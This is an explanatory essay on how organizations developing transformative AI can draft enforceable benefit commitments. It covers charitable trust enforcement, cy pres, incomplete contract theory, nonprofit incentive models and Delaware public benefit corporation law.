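# Drafting durable benefit commitments for organizations building transformative technology

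## What a benefit commitment is and who can enforce it

A benefit commitment is a promise by an organization, made at or near its founding, to serve people other than its owners. Charities have made such promises for centuries, and some companies now make them too. Anthropic, an American developer of artificial intelligence, put one in its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the purpose stated in the certificate is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

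Suppose that in 2045 the directors of a company with such a purpose control a system that does most office work more cheaply than people can. They could sell it at once to every employer, which would lower prices and put many people out of work. They could also release it slowly over twenty years, which would make the poor wait for the gains. A director could defend either vote as serving humanity in the long term. The people who wrote the clause did not foresee such a system and left no instruction on how to weigh one generation against the next.

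Transformative technology is technology that can change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, and today the term mostly refers to advanced AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of transformative AI, two of which use the industrial revolution as the yardstick, and finds all four somewhat ambiguous. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) uses a more measurable definition, AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. A drafter can leave the term loose in a statement of purpose, but a clause that imposes a duty once AI becomes transformative needs a numerical threshold like this. Someone must still decide which work counts as useful.

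Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organization's conduct away from its stated purpose, whether or not the text changes. Some management scholars define it by perception instead. *Beyond hybridity* describes it as a perceived discontinuity between an organization's actions and its identity, so whether drift has occurred depends partly on who is looking. Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019) write in *Anchors Aweigh* that inconsistent conduct can lose an organization its supporters' trust but may also be how it adapts and survives. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) replied in *Anchors Aweigh?* that scholars need a theory of "mission" before they can have one of "drift". Lawyers have the same difficulty, because they cannot measure a departure from a purpose that no one can state.

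The commitment in that case fails because readers can no longer tell what it requires. The other way a benefit commitment fails is that its requirements are clear but nobody can enforce them. For example, a company might announce that it will give a tenth of its profits to public health, then stop after five years, and nobody who loses by the change would have the right to sue.

Fixing one of these two failures makes the other worse. A precise duty is easier to verify, meaning to prove to a court or other outside judge, but precise wording becomes outdated sooner. Some donors, for example, left money specifically for tuberculosis hospitals before medical advances left those hospitals with far fewer patients. Loose wording lasts longer, but it hands the decision to whoever holds the residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the document leaves open.

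### Where a promise can be written

An organization can put much the same promise in documents of very different legal force. In its announcements, Anthropic describes its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", which is not the wording of its certificate. Different people can change the two sentences, and different people have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. The usual American position, from the weakest instrument to the strongest, is roughly this:

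| Instrument | Who may change it | Who has standing |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Management, at any time | Usually nobody, unless the statement misled consumers or investors |
| Board policy | The board, by ordinary vote | Usually nobody outside the organization |
| Contract covenant | The parties, by agreement | The parties, and outsiders to whom the contract gives rights |
| Corporate charter | For a company, normally the board and the stockholders | Mainly stockholders |
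| Trust deed or charitable purpose | Mainly a court, within legal limits | The attorney general, trustees, and in some states a few others |
| Agreement with a regulator | The organization and the regulator, sometimes with a court's approval | The regulator |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names |

The order follows how hard it is to change the words. A chief executive can delete a sentence from a website in an afternoon. A charter amendment needs votes, which are hard to get when the voters disagree, unless the people who want the change hold most of the shares. Anthropic has changed its purpose clause. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the 2021 certificate, in which the company promised AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; the "long term benefit" wording came later. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation,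 a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of affected people and a stated public benefit, but that status does not prevent it from amending the clause.

Stronger commitments take away the organization's power to rewrite the promise alone. Justia's 2023 text of the Delaware Code allows a charitable trust's purpose to be changed only by the routes the code provides, and applies the same rule to trusts for non-charitable purposes. A non-charitable trust may have no identifiable beneficiary. Under Justia's 2020 text of the relevant section, the trust's terms may appoint someone to enforce it, and a court can appoint someone if there is no such person. Agreements with regulators often arise from disputes. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Charities Regulation 101* describes settlements that require a charity to change its practices, report periodically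 or accept monitoring.

A commitment can be hard to change and still be poorly enforced. A covenant is a specific promise in a contract to do or not do something, often for a fixed number of years. The two parties can agree to cancel it at any time, but a party with money at stake has a strong reason to sue over a breach. A charitable purpose is much harder to change, but the only person able to enforce it may be a public official with other duties.

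### Fiduciary duty and the attorney general

Directors and trustees have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a purpose or for other people. In an ordinary company, they owe this duty to the company and its stockholders. In a charity, they must serve the charity's purpose, and they can breach the duty by self-dealing or by being careless with the charity's assets.

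A duty is of little use unless someone can enforce it. The beneficiaries of a private trust can go to court themselves, but a trust to relieve poverty or benefit humanity has no particular person who can do so. The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, traces the solution to early English common law, in which the king's law officers protected subjects who could not defend themselves. Courts let the attorney general represent the public as the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, and American state attorneys general inherited the role. They can investigate, demand documents, issue subpoenas and ask a court for relief. They may not replace the trustees' judgment with their own on matters within the trustees' discretion, and the courts have final authority to interpret the law.

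This authority covers charities in any legal form. A for-profit company does not become a charity by writing a public purpose into its charter, so the authority does not cover it.

Attorney general oversight may give even charities little protection. The California Attorney General told the California Supreme Court that the office supervises well over 100,000 organizations. An attorney general may also decline to act. In *Ames v. Attorney General* (as published by Justia), a Massachusetts court held that such a refusal was a "purely executive decision" that no court could review.

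States differ on who else may sue. New York lets beneficiaries sue only if they belong to a class "sharply defined and limited in number", as the law firm Farrell Fritz explains in *Representation of Charities by the Attorney General*. A class made up of all humanity would not meet that test. Donors generally have no standing either unless the trust grants it, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, so a founder who wants standing has to write it into the trust.

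California allows more people to sue. Its list, which FindLaw gives as current to January 2026, includes the charity itself, its officers and directors, people with a property or contractual interest in the assets, and anyone to whom the attorney general grants "relator" status, or permission to sue on the public's behalf. The Supreme Court of California's *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) shows how a board might try to stop someone on such a list from suing. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, sued her four fellow directors over a settlement with the founder's son. Six months later the four re-elected one another and left her off the board. The lower courts then threw out her claims because she was no longer a director.

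The supreme court reversed. The statute requires only that the plaintiff be a director when she files the suit, and any other reading would let directors end a lawsuit by removing the person who filed it. The rule for stockholders is stricter. In California, a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf generally has to keep the shares until the case ends.

### Cy pres and deviation

Standing determines who may sue to hold an organization to its purpose. Courts also have two doctrines for changing terms that no longer make sense. Deviation lets a court change a trust's administrative terms, such as the list of investments that trustees may hold. Cy pres, from the Old French for "as near as possible", lets a court change the purpose itself.

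According to the legal scholar Sarah Waldeck, writing in Jotwell in 2024, deviation requires new circumstances that impair the trust's working so badly that they threaten its purpose. She writes that cy pres requires that the specific purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and that the founder had a charitable intent more general than that purpose. The Maine Legislature's *Cy pres* statute also covers a purpose that has become wasteful, and provides that the trust does not fail in such a case. The New York Community Trust (2013) notes that nonprofit corporations come under slightly different rules.

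In the leading example, *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a donor had left money in trust to support the abolition of American slavery, and emancipation then left the gift without a purpose. The Massachusetts court appointed an official to draw up a new scheme in keeping with the donor's intent. *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine* (Ryan 2023) collects many similar later cases, in which courts redirected tuberculosis money to respiratory disease and polio money to childhood illness.

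Courts can also refuse to change the terms of a gift. In 1963 a Connecticut court declined to apply cy pres to a fund for Jews in the donor's native Poland. The Holocaust had destroyed the people the fund was meant for, but the court found no general intent behind the gift. Agreement among the parties may not be enough either. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Latimer Trust*, a cemetery and a trustee jointly asked to change a trust for two burial lots, and the court found no basis for the changes under either doctrine.

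Insisting on the founder's intent helps prevent a gift from being redirected to a purpose the founder did not want. English law once had a second form of cy pres, which belonged to the crown and ignored the donor's wishes. In 1754 a court used it to redirect a gift for Jewish education, then unlawful in England, to support a Christian preacher.

Ryan also ran a regression on 1,234 American decisions. The odds that a court would apply cy pres were about twice as high for trusts with a medical purpose as for those without one, and about 83 percent lower where a fallback clause sent the property back to the founder's family or on to someone else. The data cover only disputes that ended in a published opinion, and Ryan suggests that medical and educational trusts may have fared well because better drafters wrote them and stated both a general aim and a specific purpose. The fallback result is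 easier to interpret, since a court has less reason to choose a new use for the money when the founder has already said where it should go.

The doctrines are less distinct in practice than on paper. In *Confusing Cy Près* (2023), Ryan found that judges often use deviation to change a trust's purpose. When they do, they don't have to ask whether the founder had a wider intent, which is the question that protects the founder.

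Neither doctrine would be much use for a purpose as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity, even in a charity. No court would have occasion to adapt such a purpose, because it is hard to think of an event, short of human extinction, that would make it impossible. The people running the organization would adapt it themselves, case by case, by deciding what benefit means.

### Four questions for any commitment

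To assess any benefit commitment, one therefore needs to know its wording, who interprets it, who can change it, and who can enforce it. The Supreme Court of California's decision in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) shows why one needs all four.

The college opened in 1914 to teach osteopathy, a school of medicine that emphasizes the muscles and skeleton and treatment by hand. Its articles described an osteopathic college teaching all branches of learning "which now pertain or which may in the future pertain" to health. In 1961 the board resolved to seek accreditation as an ordinary medical school, and the board's defenders cited that wording in support.

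The trustees interpreted the commitment first, and three of the twenty-six disagreed with the rest. The attorney general then concluded that the changes would not harm the public interest. The court rejected that test because a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. The forward-looking words allowed the college to teach new subjects only so far as they helped to train osteopaths.

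The board had already amended the articles to rename the college the California College of Medicine. Under the court's reasoning, the amendment could not free money donated for osteopathy for other uses.

The hardest question was whether the three dissenting trustees could sue, since the attorney general had declined to sue and had not given them permission. One judge thought they could not, because only the attorney general could bring such a case. The majority let them proceed, reasoning that trustees are few, so a flood of harassing suits is unlikely, and that they are best placed to notice a breach. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the college really was abandoning osteopathy, which was a question of fact.

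## Why no founding promise can cover every future

The founders of the osteopathic college in *Holt* tried in 1914 to provide for subjects that did not yet exist, and half a century later the trustees disagreed about what the wording allowed. Economists would expect such a dispute. They call an agreement incomplete if it does not say what must happen in every possible situation, and incomplete contract theory studies who decides, and who gains, when a situation is not covered. The theory began with deals between firms, but corporate charters and trust deeds have gaps for the same reasons.

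### Where the gaps come from

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, list the usual explanations for why contracts are incomplete: parties have trouble foreseeing events, writing many of them down is expensive, and so is enforcing a contract in court.

The directors in the 2045 example face an event that nobody foresaw. Even founders with better foresight would soon have too many cases to write down. Suppose they can name twenty yes-or-no facts that should affect the company's conduct, such as whether a rival has a similar system or whether the government licenses such systems. These facts can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways, and a complete charter would need an instruction for each.

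A promise can also fail when the founders foresaw and described the event it covers. A company might promise to test every system thoroughly before release. Its engineers, and perhaps its business partners, know whether a test was thorough, but a judge who hears two experts disagree may be unable to tell. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable.

Better drafting, whether by rules, standards or guiding principles, makes promises easier to write, and better measurement makes more facts verifiable. Neither provides instructions for an event that nobody imagined. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to the objectives that designers give AI systems, which also leave out much of what the designers want.

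### Who decides what the text leaves open

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. New information then makes a second run profitable, but the contract does not cover one, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding these residual rights.

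Their model has two dates. At date 0, the managers of two firms sign a contract, and each then makes an investment in the relationship that no court could verify, such as effort spent making the firm well run. At date 1, they learn how things have turned out. Decisions that were too complicated to describe in advance are now easy to describe, so the managers bargain over them and, by assumption, always reach the decision that is best for the two of them together. Ownership therefore affects only how they divide the gain. A printer who owns the press can refuse the second run, and so can charge more for agreeing to it. Each manager foresees this division, so one who expects a small share invests less at date 0.

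An owner cannot fix this by promising to interfere only when doing so helps. Residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance, so nobody can write an enforceable promise about their use. Likewise, the board of a company with a public mission can promise to use its discretion for the mission, but that promise has the same gaps as the charter.

Grossman and Hart also assume that a change of owner reveals no new information, because separate firms can agree to the same audits that an owner could order. They allow an exception when the right to audit is itself a residual right. That exception matters for a guardian, meaning a person or body separate from management that has power to protect the mission. A guardian who can vote but has no right to inspect the company's work may not know when to use that vote.

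*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership solely as the right to exclude other people from an asset, and shows how this right affects people who own nothing. In one example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to a single customer, a tycoon, and is useful only aboard one yacht. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef will later need both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, less than the training cost, so the chef does not train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he can replace the skipper, so the split is two-way and the chef gets 120 and trains. By the same reasoning, a scientist deciding whether to give ten years to an organization's mission should ask who will control the laboratory when those years are over.

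Hart and Moore note in a footnote that control and profit usually go together but don't have to. One firm can buy a share of another's profits by contract, and needs ownership only if it wants control. So founders can sell investors a share of the profits and leave the residual rights with someone who has a different purpose.

In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) describes a decision right as the right to choose from an allowed set of decisions. In those terms, a purpose clause limits the set, and the residual control rights determine who chooses from it. A purpose as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity hardly limits the set.

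### Control that changes hands

Control can change hands over time. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) study an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor wants only a financial return, while the entrepreneur also cares about nonfinancial returns, which could include a public mission. Aghion and Bolton ask whether a contract can align the two parties' aims and, if not, who should have control.

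One answer is to make control depend on events. Under an ordinary secured loan, the borrower runs the business as long as she repays, and the lender can seize assets if she defaults. In a later model, Yerramilli (2011) finds only two optimal arrangements. Either the investor has control throughout, or the manager keeps control if and only if early performance is good. But contingent control is not always best. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a comment on Aghion and Bolton's article of the same name, shows that their main result holds only under an additional condition.

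Founders could use the same device to protect a mission, letting ordinary directors run the company until some event passes control to a guardian. They would need a different event from lenders, who rely on missed payments. Missed payments are easy to prove, but a company may do the most harm to outsiders in its most profitable year. "The technology has become dangerous" describes the right event, but it would be very hard to prove in court.

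### Cost cutting that breaches no contract

A company can keep every term of its contract and still give the public less than the public expected. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model this with a prison that a government can run with its own employees or through a private contractor. The person in charge can put effort into innovations that improve quality and into innovations that cut costs but lower quality, such as hiring cheaper guards. The contract is too vague for either kind of innovation to breach it, and no court can verify the result.

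A contractor who controls the prison can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the savings while the public bears the loss of quality. Suppose, for example, that *e* units of effort cost him *e*, save 20√*e*, and lower quality by *e*. The contractor maximizes 20√*e* − *e* by choosing *e* = 100. He saves 200 and spends 100 on effort, but the public loses 100 in quality, so society gains nothing. If he had to count the loss of quality, he would maximize 20√*e* − 2*e* by choosing *e* = 25, for a total gain of 50.

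A government employee needs permission to make the change and has to share the net gain with the government. In the model, an employee whom the government cannot replace gets half of that gain and, with these numbers, would choose an effort of about 11, for a total gain of about 44. That is too little effort, but society does much better than with the contractor.

Public control has a drawback too, because weak incentives also discourage quality improvements. The contractor gets half the value of any improvement he can sell to the government, while an employee who is easy to replace gets less. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is always cheaper in their model but that its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision is clearly better where cost cutting does serious damage and either quality improvements matter little or employees have nearly as much reason as contractors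 to make them. Competition can make private provision better even in those cases, because a private supplier loses money on every harmful cut if customers can judge quality for themselves and switch suppliers.

Outsiders who bear the risks of a technology are rarely its customers, so they cannot punish a harmful cost cut by buying elsewhere. The model may also understate the danger to them, because Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. They note that in practice it could, as when a contractor fails to train prison guards.

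### Nonprofit status as a commitment

Customers and donors sometimes deal with this problem by choosing a supplier that has less to gain from cheating them. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known version of this explanation in 1980. A nonprofit may earn a profit, but it may not distribute it to the people who control the organization. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates his argument with a donor who pays for famine relief abroad and cannot see whether the food arrives. Hansmann called such cases contract failure. He thought people trust nonprofits in these cases because the managers cannot keep the money they save.

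Scholars disagree about whether the argument covers paying customers as well as donors. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts a refined version for donors but argues that nonprofits organized for their customers solve a different problem.

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned the idea into a model in which even a selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form. The founder sells a product at a price fixed in advance and only then chooses its quality, *q*, which no court can verify. Quality costs *c*(*q*) to produce, and each unit she withholds lowers her payoff by *b* through damage to her reputation or conscience. The owner of a for-profit firm keeps the savings as cash. The founder of a nonprofit can take them only as perquisites, such as better offices or longer holidays, and values each dollar of perquisites at *d*, which is less than 1.

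An owner raises quality, *q*, until the cost of the next unit exceeds *b*, what she loses by withholding it, so *c*′(*q*) = *b*. The founder of a nonprofit feels only a fraction, *d*, of the cost, so she chooses a higher quality, where *d* × *c*′(*q*) = *b*. For example, if *c*(*q*) = *q*²/2, the owner chooses *q* = *b* and the nonprofit founder chooses *q* = *b*/*d*, which is twice as high when *d* is one half. Customers who foresee this will pay more, and a founder gives up her claim to cash if the higher price is worth it.

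Glaeser and Shleifer cite evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, than nonprofit ones did. They also derive two limits on nonprofit status as a commitment. First, it works only if the founder cannot convert the organization into a for-profit company after collecting the money. In 2001 they thought American law made nonprofit status "a pretty credible commitment" on this point, though they mention abuses in hospital conversions. Second, the more money an organization makes, the more its founder gives up by taking it as perquisites rather than cash, so they expect few very profitable firms to be nonprofits.

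### An illustrative example: skipping a safety test

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. A decision-maker can skip a safety test that no contract requires. Skipping it brings the organization a gain of *G* and causes harm of *H* to outsiders. The decision-maker keeps a share *s* of the gain, which plays the same role as *d* in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, and puts a weight *w* on the harm, out of conscience or fear for her reputation. She skips the test if

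*s* × *G* > *w* × *H*.

Let *w* be 0.1 and *H* be 100, so that the right-hand side is 10.

| Decision-maker | *s* | *G* | *s* × *G* | *w* × *H* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | Skips the test |
| Nonprofit manager | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 10 | Runs the test |
| Nonprofit manager | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 10 | Skips the test |

The manager in the last two rows has the same conscience and legal form, and only the stakes have changed. The nonprofit form raises the gain at which she skips the test from 10 to 100, but a large enough gain still makes her skip it. To make her run the test when the gain is 400, the organization would have to cut her share below 0.025 or raise the weight she puts on harm above 0.4.

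Larger stakes weaken the commitment when the organization's gain grows faster than the harm its managers feel responsible for. If the harm grew tenfold along with the gain, the right-hand side would be 100 and she would still run the test. But the gain could easily grow faster with a technology whose profits go to one company while the risks fall on strangers, perhaps years later.

The last row is also not necessarily a plain case of misconduct. The manager's share and her weight on harm are both 0.1, so she skips the test exactly when the gain exceeds the harm. An economist who counted everyone's gains and losses equally would do the same, provided the 400 is new wealth and not money taken from rivals. But the people who suffer the harm of 100 may receive none of the 400, and a benefit commitment is a promise to those people. If the manager's share were 0.2, she would skip the test for any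 gain above 50, including gains smaller than the harm.

A fixed share is also too simple. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that people tire of perquisites sooner than of money, so a manager's effective share may fall as the gain grows. That makes cheating inside the nonprofit less tempting but conversion more tempting. In the example, converting the nonprofit into a company she owns would be worth 30 to the manager when *G* is 40, and 360 when *G* is 400. A drafter who expects the gain to grow should therefore protect the rule that forbids conversion at least as carefully as the rules on conduct.

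*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the comparison between the owner and the nonprofit manager. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and calls it a methodological mistake to compare what the two kinds of manager would personally gain from cheating. The example depends on giving both people the same *w*. If nobody supervises the nonprofit manager and her weight on harm is only 0.03, she skips the test even when the gain is 40, because 4 is more than 3. Weak supervision is realistic. In *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms*, Glaeser observes that nonprofit boards rarely answer to anyone outside the organization, and argues that nonprofits often come to resemble cooperatives run for their own workers.

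### Planning for payoffs when events are unknown

Maskin and Tirole doubt that unforeseen events explain incomplete contracts. In models of such contracts, the parties decide how much to invest by calculating what they expect to gain later. They must therefore know the possible payoffs and their probabilities, even if they cannot describe the inventions that would produce them. With that knowledge, they could write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details once the invention exists.

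The difficulty is getting people to report the payoffs honestly when no court can check. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain a known solution with an example. A product is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. Buyer and seller both know which, and they want the buyer to pay the true value. Their contract sets up this procedure:

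1. The buyer announces "high" and pays 14, or announces "low" and pays 10 unless the seller challenges.
2. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the product for 6.
3. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the product.

Suppose the product is worth 14 and the buyer lies. If the seller challenges him, he accepts the offer, because 14 − 6 = 8 is better than a 50% chance of 14. The seller collects 15 instead of 10, so she challenges, and the buyer ends up with −1 when honesty would have given him 0. If the product is worth 10, the buyer would refuse the offer, because 10 − 6 = 4 is worse than a 50% chance of 10. A false challenge would leave the seller with −4, so she stays silent. Both sides therefore tell the truth without a court having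 to know what the product is worth.

Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, parties who cannot describe future events do no worse than parties who can. The main condition is that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, and even that is unnecessary if they are slightly averse to risk. Maskin and Tirole criticize the foundations of incomplete contract theory, but they agree that the costs of foreseeing events and writing them into a contract matter in practice. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin acknowledges that being unable to describe events can matter where the theorem's conditions fail.

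Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answer with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. The dispute is largely about renegotiation. In the procedure above, the buyer and seller must hand 18 to a third party after a false challenge. This penalty is meant to keep them honest, but both would be better off if they agreed to keep the money, and a seller who expects such a settlement has less to fear from making a false challenge.

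Aghion and colleagues question the assumption that both sides know the value for certain and know that the other knows it. In their model, each side receives a very slightly unreliable signal of the value, and the buyer's signal is much more accurate. If the buyer always told the truth, a seller who had seen a high signal and then heard "low" would conclude that her own signal was probably wrong, and would not challenge him. A buyer with a high signal could then safely say "low", so he would not always tell the truth. This holds however small the errors are, and Aghion and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide class of such procedures. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) replies that people usually know their own preferences better than others do, and studies only errors that fit this pattern.

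The replies show that founders should not count on an elaborate truth-telling procedure. For the objection to apply, founders would also have to know more than two trading firms would. They would need to know the possible payoffs and the odds of each, for the public as well as for themselves. Founders who cannot say whether their technology will be worth a billion dollars or a tenth of the world economy do not know this. The underlying idea is still useful in drafting, because a promise to give away all profit above a fixed sum works without any forecast of what the company will sell, and auditors can check it. But the promise does not cover harm, which does not appear in the company's accounts.

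### A bargain without the public

Most of these models measure an outcome by its effect on the people who bargain. When Grossman and Hart's printer and publisher agree on a second run, they make the best decision for themselves, but people living downstream have no say, even if the ink pollutes their river.

Founders, directors and investors can settle a gap in the charter among themselves, or amend the text, and all be better off while the public, whom the benefit commitment is meant to serve, loses. In contract theory, renegotiation repairs an incomplete contract, but in an organization with a public mission it can also cause mission drift. The public also cannot take the seller's role in a truth-telling procedure. The seller knows the product and earns money from a justified challenge, whereas a member of the public usually does not know what a safety test found, earns nothing by objecting,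 and often has no standing.

In Hart and colleagues' basic model, a government official represents the public and wants whatever is best for everyone other than the prison's manager. An attorney general plays a similar role when a charity sells a hospital and the buyer has to accept covenants about its future. Hart and colleagues also consider officials with interests of their own. A corrupt politician privatizes too readily, because a contractor will pay a larger bribe for a prison he controls than a warden will pay for a job he could lose. A politician who depends on the votes of public employees privatizes too little. Hart and colleagues add that a lazy official does much the same damage as a corrupt one, by writing bad contracts and failing to enforce good ones. An attorney general with too much work could also leave a good contract unenforced.

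## The public benefit corporation: Delaware's statute and its record

A charity that abandons its purpose may have to answer to an attorney general, but a public benefit corporation (PBC) has no such overseer. Its stockholders elect the directors, and only stockholders can sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose.

Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and 42 states and the District of Columbia had similar laws by the end of 2023 (Dammann, 2024, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*). Delaware's version, which took effect in August 2013, matters most because every public benefit corporation (PBC) that had listed its shares by January 2024 was a Delaware company. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC are also Delaware companies.

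### What directors must do

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter to name at least one "specific" public benefit, but it defines public benefit broadly. The benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction in a negative effect, on a category of people, communities or interests, as long as it does not merely benefit stockholders as stockholders. A company can name clean water in one county or the welfare of all humanity.

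A PBC can also name a public benefit close to its ordinary business. In 2021 Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, became the first publicly traded company to convert to a PBC. Its charter names two benefits that a successful software company would largely provide anyway: making the industries it serves more productive and creating good jobs where it operates.

Section 365 requires directors to balance profit, the interests of affected people and the named benefit, but it gives no weights or order of priority. A director meets the duty if she has informed herself, has no personal stake in the outcome, and makes a choice that at least one person "of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve. In the 2045 example, a director could pass this test whether she voted to release the system at once or over twenty years. She would fail it if she voted without studying the question or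 stood to gain personally.

A director of a public benefit corporation does not normally have a conflict of interest just because she owns its shares. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2020) settled that point, so a director with most of her wealth in the company's stock can still decide how much profit to give up for the public.

The same act made it harder to win damages from directors. Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. The original 2013 law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, let a PBC state in its charter that a disinterested failure to balance was neither disloyal nor in bad faith. Since 2020 that has been the default, so founders who want directors to face damages for neglecting the mission must say so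 in the charter.

Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. It need not publish the report or have anyone check it, though the charter or bylaws can require both. Many other states require more, such as annual public reports, third-party evaluations, and special directors or officers responsible for the benefit, according to *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status as Welcoming* (2020), by the law firm Goodwin.

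### Who can sue

Outsiders cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and Section 367 bars any suit over balancing unless the plaintiffs own enough stock. In Dammann's example, a city cannot sue a PBC for ignoring it, even if the company's charter names the city's economic development as its public benefit.

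Stockholders who want to sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is the smaller amount. In a private PBC worth $50 billion, the plaintiffs would need a stake worth $1 billion, which only founders and large investors are likely to have. Once the company listed its shares, they would need only $2 million worth. A well-funded environmental group could buy that much stock and sue over decisions made after the purchase.

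Stockholders who sue a company for neglecting its public benefit would find it hard to win. The standard for directors is lenient, and a company that neglects its public benefit often makes more money, which leaves stockholders no financial loss to recover. *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations* (McDonnell, 2025) argues that such a suit would probably fail, though courts have had little opportunity to test this view. *The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) named the lack of case law on directors' duties as one of the main obstacles to wider use of the form.

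### The vote to enter or leave

Delaware has twice made it easier to change a company's status:

| In force from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90% of each class of shares, voting or not | Two thirds of each class of shares, voting or not |
| August 2015 | Two thirds of the stock entitled to vote | Two thirds of the stock entitled to vote |
| July 2020 | A majority of the stock entitled to vote | A majority of the stock entitled to vote |

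The 90 percent requirement applied only to becoming a PBC, and ending that status never required more than a two-thirds vote. The legislature was at first more worried about investors who had bought shares in an ordinary company and might end up in a PBC against their will. The 2013 act also gave those investors appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair value for their shares and receive that amount in cash. It gave no such right to stockholders who opposed a charter amendment ending PBC status.

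Delaware's *Senate Bill 75*, passed in 2015, kept the two-thirds vote required for a company to give up its public benefit status but no longer required it from each class of stock. If investors hold 90 shares and a foundation that cares about the mission holds a separate class of 10, the foundation could have blocked an exit under the 2013 act. After the 2015 change, 67 of the 100 votes were enough, and since 2020 only 51 have been needed. The investors can provide all of these votes, so the foundation can block an exit only if the charter gives it a veto.

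The 2020 act repealed the special voting rules, so the ordinary rule for charter amendments applies. The board must propose the amendment, but stockholders who want to abandon the public benefit form can elect directors who will do so. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, two law professors, ask what value the form still has now that stockholders can give it up so easily.

### What changes in a takeover

A PBC differs most clearly from an ordinary company when someone wants to buy it. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a dispute at craigslist, a classified-advertising website whose two controlling stockholders ran it largely as a community service and charged for few listings. After eBay, a minority stockholder, launched a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would have heavily diluted eBay's holding if it bought more shares. They said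 they were protecting craigslist's culture from a future owner who might put profit first.

The court struck the plan down. It held that directors of a for-profit company must act "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders" (quoted in Dammann). Boards of ordinary companies often justify good works by claiming that they will increase profit in the long run, and courts rarely question the claim. The craigslist directors lost partly because they admitted that they did not want to maximize profit.

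The law is stricter still when a company is up for sale. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the directors of a cosmetics company favored one bidder partly because it promised to protect the company's noteholders. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that once a sale is inevitable, directors must seek the best price for the stockholders and may not favor other groups at their expense.

A PBC's directors must balance all three interests, and nothing in the statute suspends that duty during a sale. They could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer who would keep the mission, or refuse to sell at all. McDonnell counts this freedom from the *Revlon* duty among the form's advantages. If craigslist had been a PBC, its directors could have defended their culture without having to claim that it was meant to make money.

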